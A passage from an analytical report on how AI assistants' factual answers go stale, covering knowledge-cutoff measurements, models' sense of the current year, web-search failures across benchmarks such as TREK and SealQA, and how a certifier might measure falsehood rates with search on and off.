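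Six graduate students checked a sample of 240 questions, with three students labelling each one. Their majority choice matched the RecencyQA class for 76% of the questions and was within one class of it for 81%. They agreed with RecencyQA's label for whether the rate depends on context for 78% of the questions. The students also saw a short text describing the situation, and the researchers had kept only texts that led Llama to the intended class. This probably raised the agreement on the class.

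An error of one class can change the hazard rate by a factor of four, if "within a few months" means an average of three months and "within a year" means an average of twelve. It is also unclear whether "within a year" describes the average wait before an answer changes or a deadline. If it describes the average and the hazard rate is constant, 37% of the answers would still hold after a year.

Piryani and colleagues asked six openly available models to assign the classes from the question alone. Gemma 3 did best after seeing a few worked examples, matching Llama's label for 52% of the questions and coming within one class for 79%. Because the answers were scored against Llama's labels, a model that predicted the true rates could still be marked wrong. The models are also fairly small by present standards, and a stronger one might do better.

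The researchers then gave Gemma each question in two contexts, with a different correct class in each. Gemma was right about 47% of the time in the first context and 45% in the second, but it got both right for only 14.8% of the questions. If the two results were independent, that figure would be about 21%. Gemma probably tends to stick with one class when the situation changes.

### Scheduled changes, crises and mixed samples

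A constant hazard rate assumes that a change is equally likely on any day, which is wrong for elected offices. All four changes of American president between 2000 and 2024 happened on 20 January after an election. Four changes in 25 years give a hazard rate of 0.16 per year, or a 4% chance of a change in any three months. From February to April, the true chance is close to zero, because a change would require the president to die, resign or be removed from office. A new president took over on four of the six inauguration days in that period.

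Tax rules often follow a calendar too. Britain's income tax year starts on 6 April, and governments commonly bring in new rates and allowances on that day. An answer about this year's allowance may stay correct for eleven months and then go out of date along with dozens of others. Shop prices follow the calendar less closely. Nakamura and Steinsson found that American prices change most often in the first quarter.

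The hazard rate can also depend on how long a situation has lasted. According to Shrinivasan and Razniewski, footballers often change teams every year early in their careers but only every three or four years later. A rate averaged over all footballers would be too low for a 20-year-old and too high for an established player of 30.

In a crisis, many facts can change together without a schedule. The median NICE recommendation on COVID-19 lasted 739 days. If the hazard rate had been constant, a quarter of the recommendations would have gone after 307 days and three quarters after 1,478. McFarlane and colleagues found that the first quarter had gone after 332 days, close to the prediction, but three quarters had gone after only 781. A quarter of all the recommendations therefore lasted between 739 and 781 days, a range of about six weeks.

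This is probably partly because NICE withdrew recommendations in batches. More than half of the 1,182 recommendations dealt with how to deliver health services during the pandemic, and withdrawals were common among these. The study's overall rate of updates and withdrawals was 0.00155 per day. If that rate were constant, the half-life would be 448 days, almost ten months shorter than the observed median.

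The hazard rate of a sample that mixes fast-changing and slow-changing facts falls over time, even if each fact's own rate is constant. Suppose 100 facts have a hazard rate of 2 per year and 900 have a rate of 0.02. About 104 facts change in the first year, about 86 of them from the fast group. In the second year only about 29 of the remaining facts change, because most of the fast ones have already changed. Someone who fitted a single constant rate to the first year would expect about 93 changes in the second. A certifier would do better to estimate each group's rate separately.

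Grouping the facts doesn't account for changes that happen together. Suppose a test includes 100 claims about ministers, each with a 20% chance of leaving within a year. If they leave independently, an average of 20 claims will go out of date, and rarely fewer than 12 or more than 28. If all the ministers belong to one government and leave only when it falls, the average is still 20, but there is an 80% chance that no claims go out of date and a 20% chance that all 100 do.

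## What does a model without web search get wrong about the present?

A certifier can use a hazard rate to estimate how many facts change after a given date, but the rate doesn't show which date to count from for a particular model. The obvious choice is the developer's published knowledge cutoff. At the G7 rate of 0.24 changes per year, about 6% of a model's answers about heads of government would be out of date three months after that cutoff. If the answers reflect the situation two years before the cutoff, the share on that same date would be 42%.

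### Why old pages outweigh new ones

Developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies large parts of the web. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, found that a crawl from a given year also contains many older versions of pages, such as old copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites.

Researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well each model predicted the text. They treated the month whose versions a model predicted best as its effective cutoff for Wikipedia. RedPajama's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best predicted the versions from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia texts in its training data were from before 2023. Developers use software to remove duplicates, but it missed copies that differed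 only in spacing or citation numbers. Older versions could therefore appear several times, while the articles in the March 2023 copy typically appeared once.

The effective cutoff of Pythia, another model in the study, did match the date of its Wikipedia copy, March 2020. The compilers of its training data had deliberately included that copy three times. In a version of Pythia trained without the duplicates, the effective cutoff was earlier.

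A model that predicts a 2019 article better than a newer one might still name the current officeholder when asked. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tested answers directly in *Set the Clock*, using 20,148 questions built from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. The training data of Meta's Llama 2 ran to September 2022, but when the questions gave no date, the model's answers best matched those for 2019.

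Zhao and colleagues scored answers out of 100 by their word overlap with the correct ones. The largest Llama 2 model scored 17.2 against the answers for 2022 and 55.9 when its answers could match those for any year since 2000. The second score is inflated because the test questions had about 17 different answers on average, which gave even a guess many chances to match, but the gap still suggests that many of the wrong answers had once been right.

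Training data also covers the last months before a cutoff thinly. People keep writing about an event for years, so a data set that ends in September 2022 includes three years of writing about an event from 2019 but only a month of writing about one from August 2022. Zhao and colleagues give a similar explanation for why Llama 2, when they trained it further on answers from a single year, did better with 2019 as the target than with 2022.

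### Do newer models still lag behind their cutoffs?

These models are several generations old, and test results for newer ones are more mixed. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tested 35 models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which the scores dropped. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the drop came in September 2023, ten months before the published cutoff. For xAI's Grok-4 the first drop came in November 2024, the same month as the published cutoff.

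The average score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which has a published cutoff of January 2025, fell from 1.25 out of 2 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the model's knowledge may have started to fall off nearly two years before the published cutoff. But the share of questions it declined also rose at the first drop, from 28.7% to 46.8%. If declined questions scored zero, its average on the questions it answered was about 1.75 both before and after that drop. Sonnet 4 answered fewer questions about 2023 and 2024, but apparently with the same accuracy, so its falsehood rate need not have risen.

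GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, declined only 32.2% of the questions about events after its drop. The same calculation gives an average of 0.28 for those it answered, down from 0.77, so most of its answers about those events were wrong. Two models with equally old knowledge can have very different falsehood rates, depending on how readily they decline to answer.

The drop in February 2023 appears in models from nine developers. Pęzik and colleagues think such early drops may correspond to stages in a model's training. A shared cause seems more likely for this one, such as harder questions from then on or a change in a common source of web pages, because it would be odd for nine developers to have ended a training stage in the same month.

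The most recent evidence, *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), is about finance. It has 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, about facts that first became public in that month. It fits each model's monthly accuracy with a high level, then a decline, then a low level, and reports the first month at the low level. For GPT-5.6 Sol that month was June 2026, although OpenAI's published cutoff is 16 February. The model therefore seems to know some facts from after that date, but the estimate is uncertain by about three months.

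The tests in the table measure different things, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Published cutoff | Measured date | What the date marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RedPajama | March 2023 (Wikipedia copy) | mid-2019 | best-predicted Wikipedia version (Cheng and colleagues) |
| Llama 2 | September 2022 | 2019 | year that the answers fit best (Zhao and colleagues) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | drop in score on news questions (Pęzik and colleagues) |
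| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | same |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | same |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | end of decline on finance questions (Li and colleagues) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | same |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | same |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | same |

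The last four rows are less reassuring than they look because they use the end of the decline in accuracy, which is a generous measure. Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025 and reached its low level in June 2026, its published cutoff. The end date also differed by subject, from March 2026 for market movements to August for economic policy. August is later than the published cutoff, so the model may have inferred some of the policy answers from earlier news.

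A cutoff is also a weak indicator of how much a model knows about events before that date. Haiku 4.5 correctly answered 37.0% of the finance questions for January 2025, the month before its published cutoff, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

In a separate test, Li and colleagues asked models for companies' actual quarterly earnings per share and required a number. GPT-5.6 Sol came within 10% or five cents for 87% of the results published before its decline and 31% of those published after it. Some of the 31% were presumably good guesses. The other 69% were false claims, at least some of which the model might have avoided if it had been allowed not to answer.

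### When the model knows the newer fact

Some outdated answers come from models that have learned the newer fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studied cases in which openly available models named, say, a former chief executive although they could also name the current one. Putting a date before the question led the models to give the newer fact in 61–81% of these cases. The figure does not apply to all outdated answers, since adding a date cannot help a model that never learned the newer fact.

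A certifier should distinguish both kinds of outdated answer from invented ones. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares answers with a timeline of everyone who has held a post. Naming a football club's former coach counts as stale recall, while naming someone who never coached the club counts as confabulation. Both answers are false today, but a hazard rate can help predict only stale recall.

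A model may also be wrong about the present because it does not know what year it is. If it assumes in October 2026 that it is still October 2025, it will say that Leo XIV is 70 when he is 71, even if it knows his date of birth. It will also misinterpret phrases such as "the next Olympics" and "five years ago".

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured the year that models assume in two ways. They asked directly, and they also gave the model the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 2019 there", and checked whether it continued with "was" or "will". In 13 models without chat training, the year at which the verb changed tense was off from the end of the training data by about ten months on average. In the small OLMo 2 models, which they followed through training, the stated year settled on 2023 only during chat training.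 That was the year their training data ended.

Asking a model for its cutoff is even less reliable than asking for the year. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before the drop that Pęzik and colleagues measured, and Grok-4 gave a date about a year too early. ZDNET's *ChatGPT seems to be confused about when its knowledge ends* described a similar problem in 2023, when ChatGPT gave its cutoff as January 2022 but declined questions about December 2021 as being past its cutoff.

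Models also misdate some facts that they otherwise get right. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) reports that eight models' scores dropped by 21.7% on average when the time references in their answers also had to be correct. Such errors matter for dated replies like "As of March 2025, Francis".

### Daily Oracle: a test of prediction

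In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) tracked models' accuracy over five years of news. Their test, Daily Oracle, uses language models to write questions from each day's articles, such as whether a House committee will vote unanimously for a bill by March 2024. The set they analysed has 16,783 true/false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions about events from January 2020 to December 2024.

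Over that period, the models' average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true/false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions. Dai and colleagues give the declines as 21.55% and 11.33%, which are relative figures. The declines are about 14 and 7 percentage points.

The effect of the cutoff itself is less clear. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell by an average of 4.2% a year before its cutoff and 18.5% a year after it, but its true/false accuracy fell more slowly after the cutoff than before. Across the five models with known cutoffs and both question types, the decline was steeper after the cutoff in six of ten comparisons.

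These figures do not show how quickly a model's answers go out of date. A model may remember the outcome of an event before its cutoff, but it has to predict the outcome of a later one. Wrongly predicting a committee vote is a different failure from naming a dead pope as the current one. Every Daily Oracle question is about something new, whereas most claims in a certifier's sample would concern facts that stay the same. Dai and colleagues also counted refusals as wrong answers, which is why Mixtral-8x7B scored 36% on the true/false questions of 2024, below the 50% expected from guessing. A falsehood rate would leave those refusals out.

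Dai and colleagues also gave the models the article each question came from, which contained the answer. Accuracy rose to around 90%, but for most models it still declined over the years. They attribute the remaining decline to the models' outdated grasp of language and events.

### Overturned findings and amended law

The election of a new pope is widely reported, but a correction to a scientific finding may be only a notice that few people read. The original claim stays in news stories, textbooks and later papers, so the training data may contain far more copies of it than of the correction.

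Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, built 16,501 medical questions from systematic reviews. For 512 of them, the medical consensus had changed. All eight models they tested relied on outdated knowledge to some extent. The questions complement the hazard rates for reviews, which measure how often changes happen, by testing whether a model's answers reflect those changes.

Thelwall and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 widely discussed studies that had been retracted or had raised other serious concerns. It assessed each study 30 times, and none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. When they asked the model whether 61 claims from retracted papers were true, it responded positively about two-thirds of the time. Some of those responses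 may have been correct, because a paper can be retracted for misconduct or a faulty method and still contain true claims. But a model that misses these retractions can't warn users about the claims that are false.

Comparable counts for law are scarce. In one example from workplace regulation, Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed attention. The model relied on less protective American thresholds and did not mention that the European Union had set a limit of 15 in February 2024, two months after the model's published cutoff.

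Pęzik and colleagues treat this as outdated knowledge, but a European limit does not change American law, so whether the answer is wrong depends on where the workers are. The example is more useful as a warning about sampling, because the question is time-sensitive but contains no word like "current" or "latest", and a certifier who looked for such words would miss it.

### Putting the date and recent facts into the system prompt

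The simplest remedy is to tell the model what it is missing. Developers can put the date in the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, as Meta does for Llama 3. They can also add facts. Anthropic's published instructions for Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, included the winner of the November 2024 American presidential election and the date of his inauguration, 20 January 2025. Both events came before the model's published cutoff at the end of January. The company may have added them because training data covers the last months before a cutoff thinly, which would fit the drop in December 2024 that Pęzik and colleagues measured.

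Supplying a fact probably works well for questions about that fact, but a few supplied facts will hardly change the falsehood rate in a sample of 1,000 claims. Supplied facts also go out of date, and the developer has to remember to replace them.

Stating the year in a prompt can change many of a model's answers. Zhao and colleagues added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question, along with five worked examples of time-sensitive questions. Llama 2's score against the 2022 answers rose from 17.2 to 27.4, close to the 27.9 it reached with further training on 2022 answers. Some of the gain may come from the examples, since those in the comparison prompt were questions whose answers do not change.

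However, a model can state the date it is given and still fail to apply it. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a small OLMo 2 model with system prompts that each gave one of 351 years, from 1900 to 2250. The model then stated the right year for 94.6% of them, but its verb tenses matched the year for only 1.7%. The much larger Qwen3.5-27B stated every year correctly, and its tenses matched for 53.3%. These tests are harsh for certification, because a deployed model usually needs to shift its sense of the present by only a year or two. A wrong verb tense also does not prove that the model would name the wrong president.

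Giving a model a date can decide whether it passes, even if this corrects only some of its outdated answers. Suppose a model makes 50 false claims out of 1,000, all of them outdated, and has also learned the newer fact in 20 of these cases. If a date corrects 61–81% of those 20, as in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, the number of false claims falls to between 34 and 38. With the pass mark of 38 from the earlier examples, the model fails without the date and passes with it. The other 30 answers stay wrong because the model hasn't learned the newer facts.

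### What an auditor should record

A single cutoff date leaves out most of what a reader of the certificate needs. An auditor should record:

- **Version and published dates.** These include the release date and every cutoff the developer gives, with its definition. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the end of the training data. Some developers publish nothing, and *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) lists no public cutoff for DeepSeek-V3.2. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends the release date as the firm upper limit, except for facts that the developer later adds to the system prompt.
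- **Measured dates for each subject that the certificate covers.** The auditor should give the month in which accuracy starts to fall and the month in which it levels off. Results from a related model are no substitute, since *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that larger Qwen models gave more up-to-date answers than smaller ones.
- **Kinds of answer on either side of those months.** Current, outdated, invented and declined answers need separate counts.
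- **The year the model assumes** when nobody supplies a date.
- **The system prompt used in the test,** including any date and recent facts. Companies that build products on a model often write their own prompts, so a rate measured with the date supplied may not hold for their users.

Counting from the month in which a model's accuracy starts to fall, rather than from its published cutoff, is a safer way to estimate how many of its answers have gone out of date. For Haiku 5.5 on finance questions, that month is October 2025, eight months before the published cutoff. The estimate will be somewhat too high, because the model still learned some of the facts from those eight months.

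## Does web search keep answers up to date?

A model whose training data ends in March 2025 can still name Leo XIV as pope in June if it searches the web. To get this right, it has to decide to search, write a suitable query, find a recent enough page, and rely on that page rather than on older ones or its own memory.

Each of these steps can fail. The assistant may answer "Who is the pope?" from memory and never search. If it assumes the year is still 2024, it may search for "pope 2024". Even if the query is good, the search engine may rank well-known older pages about Francis above news of the election. And if the results include one report of the election and three older pages that call Francis the pope, the assistant may follow the older pages. Copilot's answer to NOS looks like a failure of this last kind, because it gave the date of Francis's death and still named him as the current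 pope.

### Missed searches

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, the magazine Wired asked several AI assistants about it. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review article, quotes ChatGPT's reply: "That didn't happen." ChatGPT then denied both the invasion and the capture. Perplexity, an assistant built around web search, rejected the question's premise and added that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". The AI critic Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google did not make this mistake.

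Wired called such answers "expected behavior", since the ChatGPT model it used had a knowledge cutoff in September 2024. The Tow Center, the Columbia University research group behind the CJR article, disagreed. When it asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches. Searches take time and computing power, so developers use software to decide which questions need one, and they don't publish the rules. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so given it fewer resources.

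The Tow Center's explanation is plausible, but other things may have changed in those two days. Many more reports were surely available by 5 January. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after Wired's test, and the error already seemed to be fixed. He attributed this to OpenAI's staff correcting such mistakes by hand. Outsiders who see only the replies can't easily tell these explanations apart. A few replies about one event also can't show how often assistants miss breaking news.

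Perplexity's reply is hard to grade because it combines a true statement about late 2025 with an undated denial that the United States had captured Maduro. A certifier should count that denial as a false claim. CJR calls the reply technically accurate because it gives a date, but that seems too generous.

Assistants can also give outdated answers when users explicitly ask for the latest facts. In *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?*, a Tom's Guide reporter asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini five questions soon after Apple announced the iPhone 18 Pro. Claude had access to search but named the iPhone 17 series as the newest. The other two named the new models, and all three correctly named the winner of the 2026 World Cup. The article does not report whether Claude searched before answering the iPhone question, so it may not have searched, or it may have relied on an old page.

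### TREK: finding the step that failed

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tried to trace each failure to a particular step. Their test, TREK, has 144 English questions about fast-changing facts. Of these, 49 come from FreshQA, the question set in *FreshLLMs*, and 31 from InfoDeepSeek, whose questions require several rounds of searching. The other 64 come from *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), whose questions lead search engines to conflicting or unhelpful pages.

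GPT-5.4, with its reasoning effort set to high, answered 48.6% of the questions correctly from memory and 70.1% with OpenAI's web search. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 34.0% to 64.6%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 26.4% to 49.3%. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since, so these scores are for an earlier generation. They are also imprecise because there were only 144 questions. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's score with search is about 62% to 77%.

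The share of wrong answers can overstate how often a system says something false, because declined questions count as wrong. The questions are also hard. GPT-5.4 with search answered 85.7% of the FreshQA questions correctly but only 54.7% of the SealQA questions.

The prompts for the FreshQA and SealQA questions made the task easier by naming a year and asking for the answer as of that year, which is a version of the stated-date rule. A model that wrongly assumes it is 2024 would do better in TREK than with a user who only asks who the pope is. The year was 2025 for 91 of the 144 questions and 2026 for only 21. GPT-5.4's published cutoff is 31 August 2025, so it had probably learned many of the answers in training. Naming a past year also creates a risk, because a page from 2026 can be too new for a question about 2025.

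The benefit of searching depended heavily on the search tool. This table gives the percentage of questions that GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller openly available model, answered correctly with each one:

| Search tool | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.8-27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.6 | 16.7 |
| DuckDuckGo | 36.1 | 31.9 |
| Tavily | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Claude's web search | 43.1 | 47.2 |
| OpenAI's web search | 70.1 | 42.4 |

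With every search tool except OpenAI's, GPT-5.4 did worse than with no search. Most of the loss came from the 31 InfoDeepSeek questions. GPT-5.4 got 17 of these right from memory but only six with Tavily, while its total for the other 113 questions stayed the same. The comparison somewhat favors OpenAI's search, because GPT-5.4 used it directly but reached Claude's through another model that passed on a list of results. Still, a certificate for "GPT-5.4 with web search" would mean little unless it named the tool.

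Hu and colleagues ran two checks on wrong answers. In the first, which covers the search, software compares the pages the system retrieved with the reference pages known to contain the answer. If any reference pages are missing, a language model looks for the same information in the pages the system found. If the information isn't there, the language model judges the queries. The fault lies with the search engine if the queries were sensible, and with the system that wrote them if they were poor.

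The second check tests how the system used its pages. The same model answers the question again using only the reference pages. If it still gets the answer wrong, it has failed to interpret them. If it gets the answer right, it tries once more with the reference pages mixed into the original search results. A wrong answer at this point means the other pages distracted it.

An answer can fail both checks. Two PhD students reviewed 94 failures by hand and agreed closely with the automatic labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

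For GPT-5.4, 88.9% of the reviewed failures involved a problem after retrieval, compared with 27.8% that involved the queries or the search engine. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 100% and 23.1%. Most of the problems after retrieval occurred because conflicting pages distracted the models, though interpretation failures became more common as the questions got harder.

These shares are based on few cases. The percentages and significance tests are consistent with 18 failures for GPT-5.4, 16 of them with a problem after retrieval, and 26 for Gemini. GPT-5.4 missed 43 questions, but Hu and colleagues first excluded errors that were not the system's fault, such as those where the reference answer had gone out of date.

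If the original search missed a reference page, the researchers added it before testing for distraction, so a model could fail that test because of a conflict it never faced in the original run. At least three of GPT-5.4's 18 failures involved both a missed page and distraction. In such cases, the distraction label is a prediction that better search alone would not have fixed the answer. The share of failures under each label is also a poor guide to how often consumer products fail to search, since their software may skip a search to save time and money.

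### How models handle conflicting pages

Search results change from day to day, so Hu and colleagues also built a version of TREK with fixed pages. Each question comes with its reference pages and up to 20 distracting ones. Some of the distracting pages are out of date, and others are current but answer a slightly different question. In the paper's example, an old page lists Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea as tied with four Grammy wins, while a newer page names Taylor Swift as the artist with the most Album of the Year awards. A model that picks the newest page would answer this question wrong.

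The researchers made two further kinds of page themselves. They put new dates on old pages, as some websites do to attract clicks, and they changed names or numbers in reference pages to make them false. They gave these pages made-up web addresses such as "totally-real-news.info", then tested the models with the addresses of all pages visible and with all of them hidden. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4-mini:

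| Pages supplied with the question | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Reference pages only | 70.8% |
| Plus outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Plus outdated and off-target pages | 55.6% |
| Plus natural and altered pages, addresses visible | 43.1% |
| The same pages, addresses hidden | 34.0% |

The number of distracting pages was similar in the last four rows, so the kinds of page explain most of the decline. Outdated pages alone lowered accuracy by about six points. The model seems to rely largely on dates to identify them, because accuracy fell by 7.3 points when the researchers swapped the dates of outdated and reference pages. Swapping the web addresses of altered and reference pages lowered accuracy by 23.6 points.

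The last two rows represent a more hostile web than most users meet, since half of the distracting pages are altered. Two annotators could identify the right answer to all 30 questions they checked, but Hu and colleagues don't rule out that other questions are ambiguous. To save money, they did not run this version on GPT-5.4 itself.

An earlier study found that outdated pages did more harm. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and used language models to turn changed sentences into 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. They then built a search engine over old and new versions of the articles. It favoured newer pages, and in the prompt they gave the model the current date and told it to prefer recent information.

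Answers scored 1 if correct, 0 if the model said it was unsure and −1 if wrong. The best of the three models, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, averaged 51.7% of the maximum score. Adding an outdated passage to the current one lowered performance by at least 20%. The models usually admitted uncertainty when they had no relevant passage, but tended to give confident wrong answers when the search engine returned only the outdated one, so a model can have a higher falsehood rate with an outdated page than with no relevant page.

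GPT-5.4-mini's six-point loss is about 9% of its score with the reference pages alone, less than half the drop in HoH. Newer models that reason before answering are probably better at using dates. But the tests also differ in difficulty. Two versions of a Wikipedia article may differ by only one number, which makes the outdated one hard to spot, and HoH subtracts points for wrong answers.

Another weakness of HoH for certification is that it can count corrected errors as outdated facts. Ouyang and colleagues trained a small model to separate factual changes from rewording, and it was 96.8% accurate. But a factual change can mean either that the world changed or that an editor corrected a mistake. Shrinivasan and Razniewski found that only about 9% of the changes they sampled in Wikidata reflected something new. If Wikipedia is at all similar, many of HoH's "outdated" answers were never true.

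### When search makes answers worse

Search can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Pham and colleagues tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on Seal-Hard, a set of 254 search questions from SealQA, which they labelled by how often the answers change. Without search, the model correctly answered 26 of the 79 questions whose answers don't change. With Google results added to the prompt, it correctly answered only 12. On the 64 questions with fast-changing answers, it went from four correct answers to five. Across all 254 questions, its accuracy fell from 22.4% to 11.0% with search.

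GPT-4.1 handled search better, using the tool built into ChatGPT. Its accuracy rose from 1.6% to 17.2% on fast-changing questions but fell from 21.5% to 17.7% on unchanging ones, for an overall gain of 5.5 percentage points. GPT-5, with high reasoning effort, went from 37.8% to 63.8% overall, so the problem may well be shrinking. However, Pham and colleagues tested GPT-5 after they had published the questions, so it could have learned the answers in training or found the question set online.

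Old information is only part of what makes SealQA hard. GPT-4.1 answered only 48.0% of the questions correctly even when the only page it was given contained the right answer. Five researchers with unlimited Google searches and 15 minutes per question averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50. The question writers had revised each question until several models failed it repeatedly. That makes SealQA useful for finding weaknesses, but a certifier can't use its scores to estimate how often an assistant will mislead ordinary users.

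### News answers from deployed assistants

The broadest evidence on ordinary products comes from a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious problems with sources, and 20% had major accuracy issues, including outdated information and invented details.

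None of these figures measures how often answers are outdated. The 45% includes answers that may be true but attribute a statement to the wrong source, and Gemini's 76% was largely due to poor sourcing. The 20% is closer to a falsehood rate, but it counts answers instead of claims and combines outdated facts with invented ones, and better search is less likely to fix the invented ones. The study also assesses only the final answer, not the steps behind it, so it can't show whether an assistant read the wrong page or didn't search at all, a distinction TREK tries to make.

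The assistants have changed since then, and their answers were already somewhat better than in a BBC study published in February 2025. The EBU said in October 2025 it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Regular rounds would be more useful to a certifier than a single large one, as long as the broadcasters keep the mix of questions similar.

### Live web or frozen pages?

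A certifier has to choose between testing a system on the live web and giving it a fixed set of saved pages. Users get the live web, and only a live test can show whether an assistant finds out about a resignation that happened yesterday, because that depends on the search engine's index as well as the model.

Nobody can exactly repeat a test that uses live web search. Suppose a system makes 30 false claims out of 1,000 in April and 42 in June. The developer may have changed the model, the search company may have changed its rankings, or other people may have edited or deleted the pages. Some of the right answers will have changed too. The certifier can't tell from the two totals which of these changes caused the increase. Even on a single day, the same question can trigger a search in one conversation but not in another, so the certifier should ask each question several times.

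Saving the queries, the retrieved pages and the time of each search lets an outside reviewer check whether the marker was right. The reviewer can also give the saved pages to the model again to see if it repeats its answer, but can't repeat the search itself.

With frozen pages, a certifier can give two versions of a model the same evidence and compare how well they handle conflicts. But the pages go out of date. An assistant that reads pages saved in early April 2025 should name Francis as pope, and it will keep getting full marks for this as long as the answer key has the same date as the pages. Its score can't show whether it would have found the news of Leo XIV's election. Ouyang and colleagues reduce the problem by adding new Wikipedia copies every month, but each copy is still older than the day of the test.

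The falsehood rate on the certificate should come from tests on the live web, because it is a claim about what users are told. A certifier can combine these with a frozen test to check new versions, much as TREK uses live questions to find the common failures and fixed pages to study them.

### Searching the web as of an earlier date

A certifier could try to get the benefits of both by rerunning an April test in October with a search engine that returns only pages from before April. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from forecasting research, where scientists ask a model to predict events that have already happened and try to hide the outcome from it.

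Search engines' date filters often let through information from after the chosen date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked date-filtered results from Google and DuckDuckGo for almost 400 forecasting questions each. At least one page contained major information from after the chosen date for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. Pages revealed the answer outright for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

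Later information leaks into search results partly because websites update old pages without changing the date that search engines use. An old article may also have a box of links to recent stories, and even the lack of a mention of an event can be a clue that it did not happen. The leaks made the model look much better at forecasting than it was. The Brier score measures the error in stated probabilities, and is 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.25 for always saying 50%. The model's score improved from 0.24 with clean pages to 0.10 with pages that strongly hinted at the answer or gave it away.

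A leak of later information can lower a system's score as well as raise it. If an assistant is asked who was pope on 10 April 2025 and its search returns a page edited in May, it may answer "Leo XIV", which is wrong for that date.

Search rankings can leak information about later events even when every page predates them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a search for "jan 6" restricted to articles from before 2020. Pages related to American politics ranked highly, presumably because of the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. A filter that checks each page for mentions of later events would not catch this.

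*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines four defences against leaks. The search engine filters by date, a language model screens the results for leaks, the system's other data tools stop at the chosen date, and the software blocks pages that settle the question, such as a prediction market about it. This should catch far more leaks than a date filter alone, though it doesn't correct for the search ranking. *Temporal Leakage* recommends using saved, dated copies of the web. A certifier who wants to rerun the April test in October therefore has to save the pages in April.

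### Why should results with search on and off be separate?

A single falsehood rate for an assistant with web search reflects what the model learned in training, how often it searches and how well it uses the results. Separate tests can distinguish these effects. Suppose a certifier checks 1,000 claims, of which 40 concern facts that have changed since the model's training. The certifier runs the test with search off, with a search for every question, and with the system choosing when to search, as it does for users.

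| Condition | False claims about 960 unchanged facts | False claims about 40 changed facts | Falsehood rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search off | 20 | 38 | 5.8% |
| Search for every question | 29 | 6 | 3.5% |
| System decides when to search | 22 | 18 | 4.0% |

The system meets the pass mark of 38 false claims from the earlier examples only if the certifier forces it to search every time. Users would get the version that decides for itself when to search, which fails at 4.0%. That version makes 12 more false claims about changed facts than the forced-search version, but seven fewer about unchanged ones. A developer could try to keep most of that reduction by improving how the system recognises time-sensitive questions.

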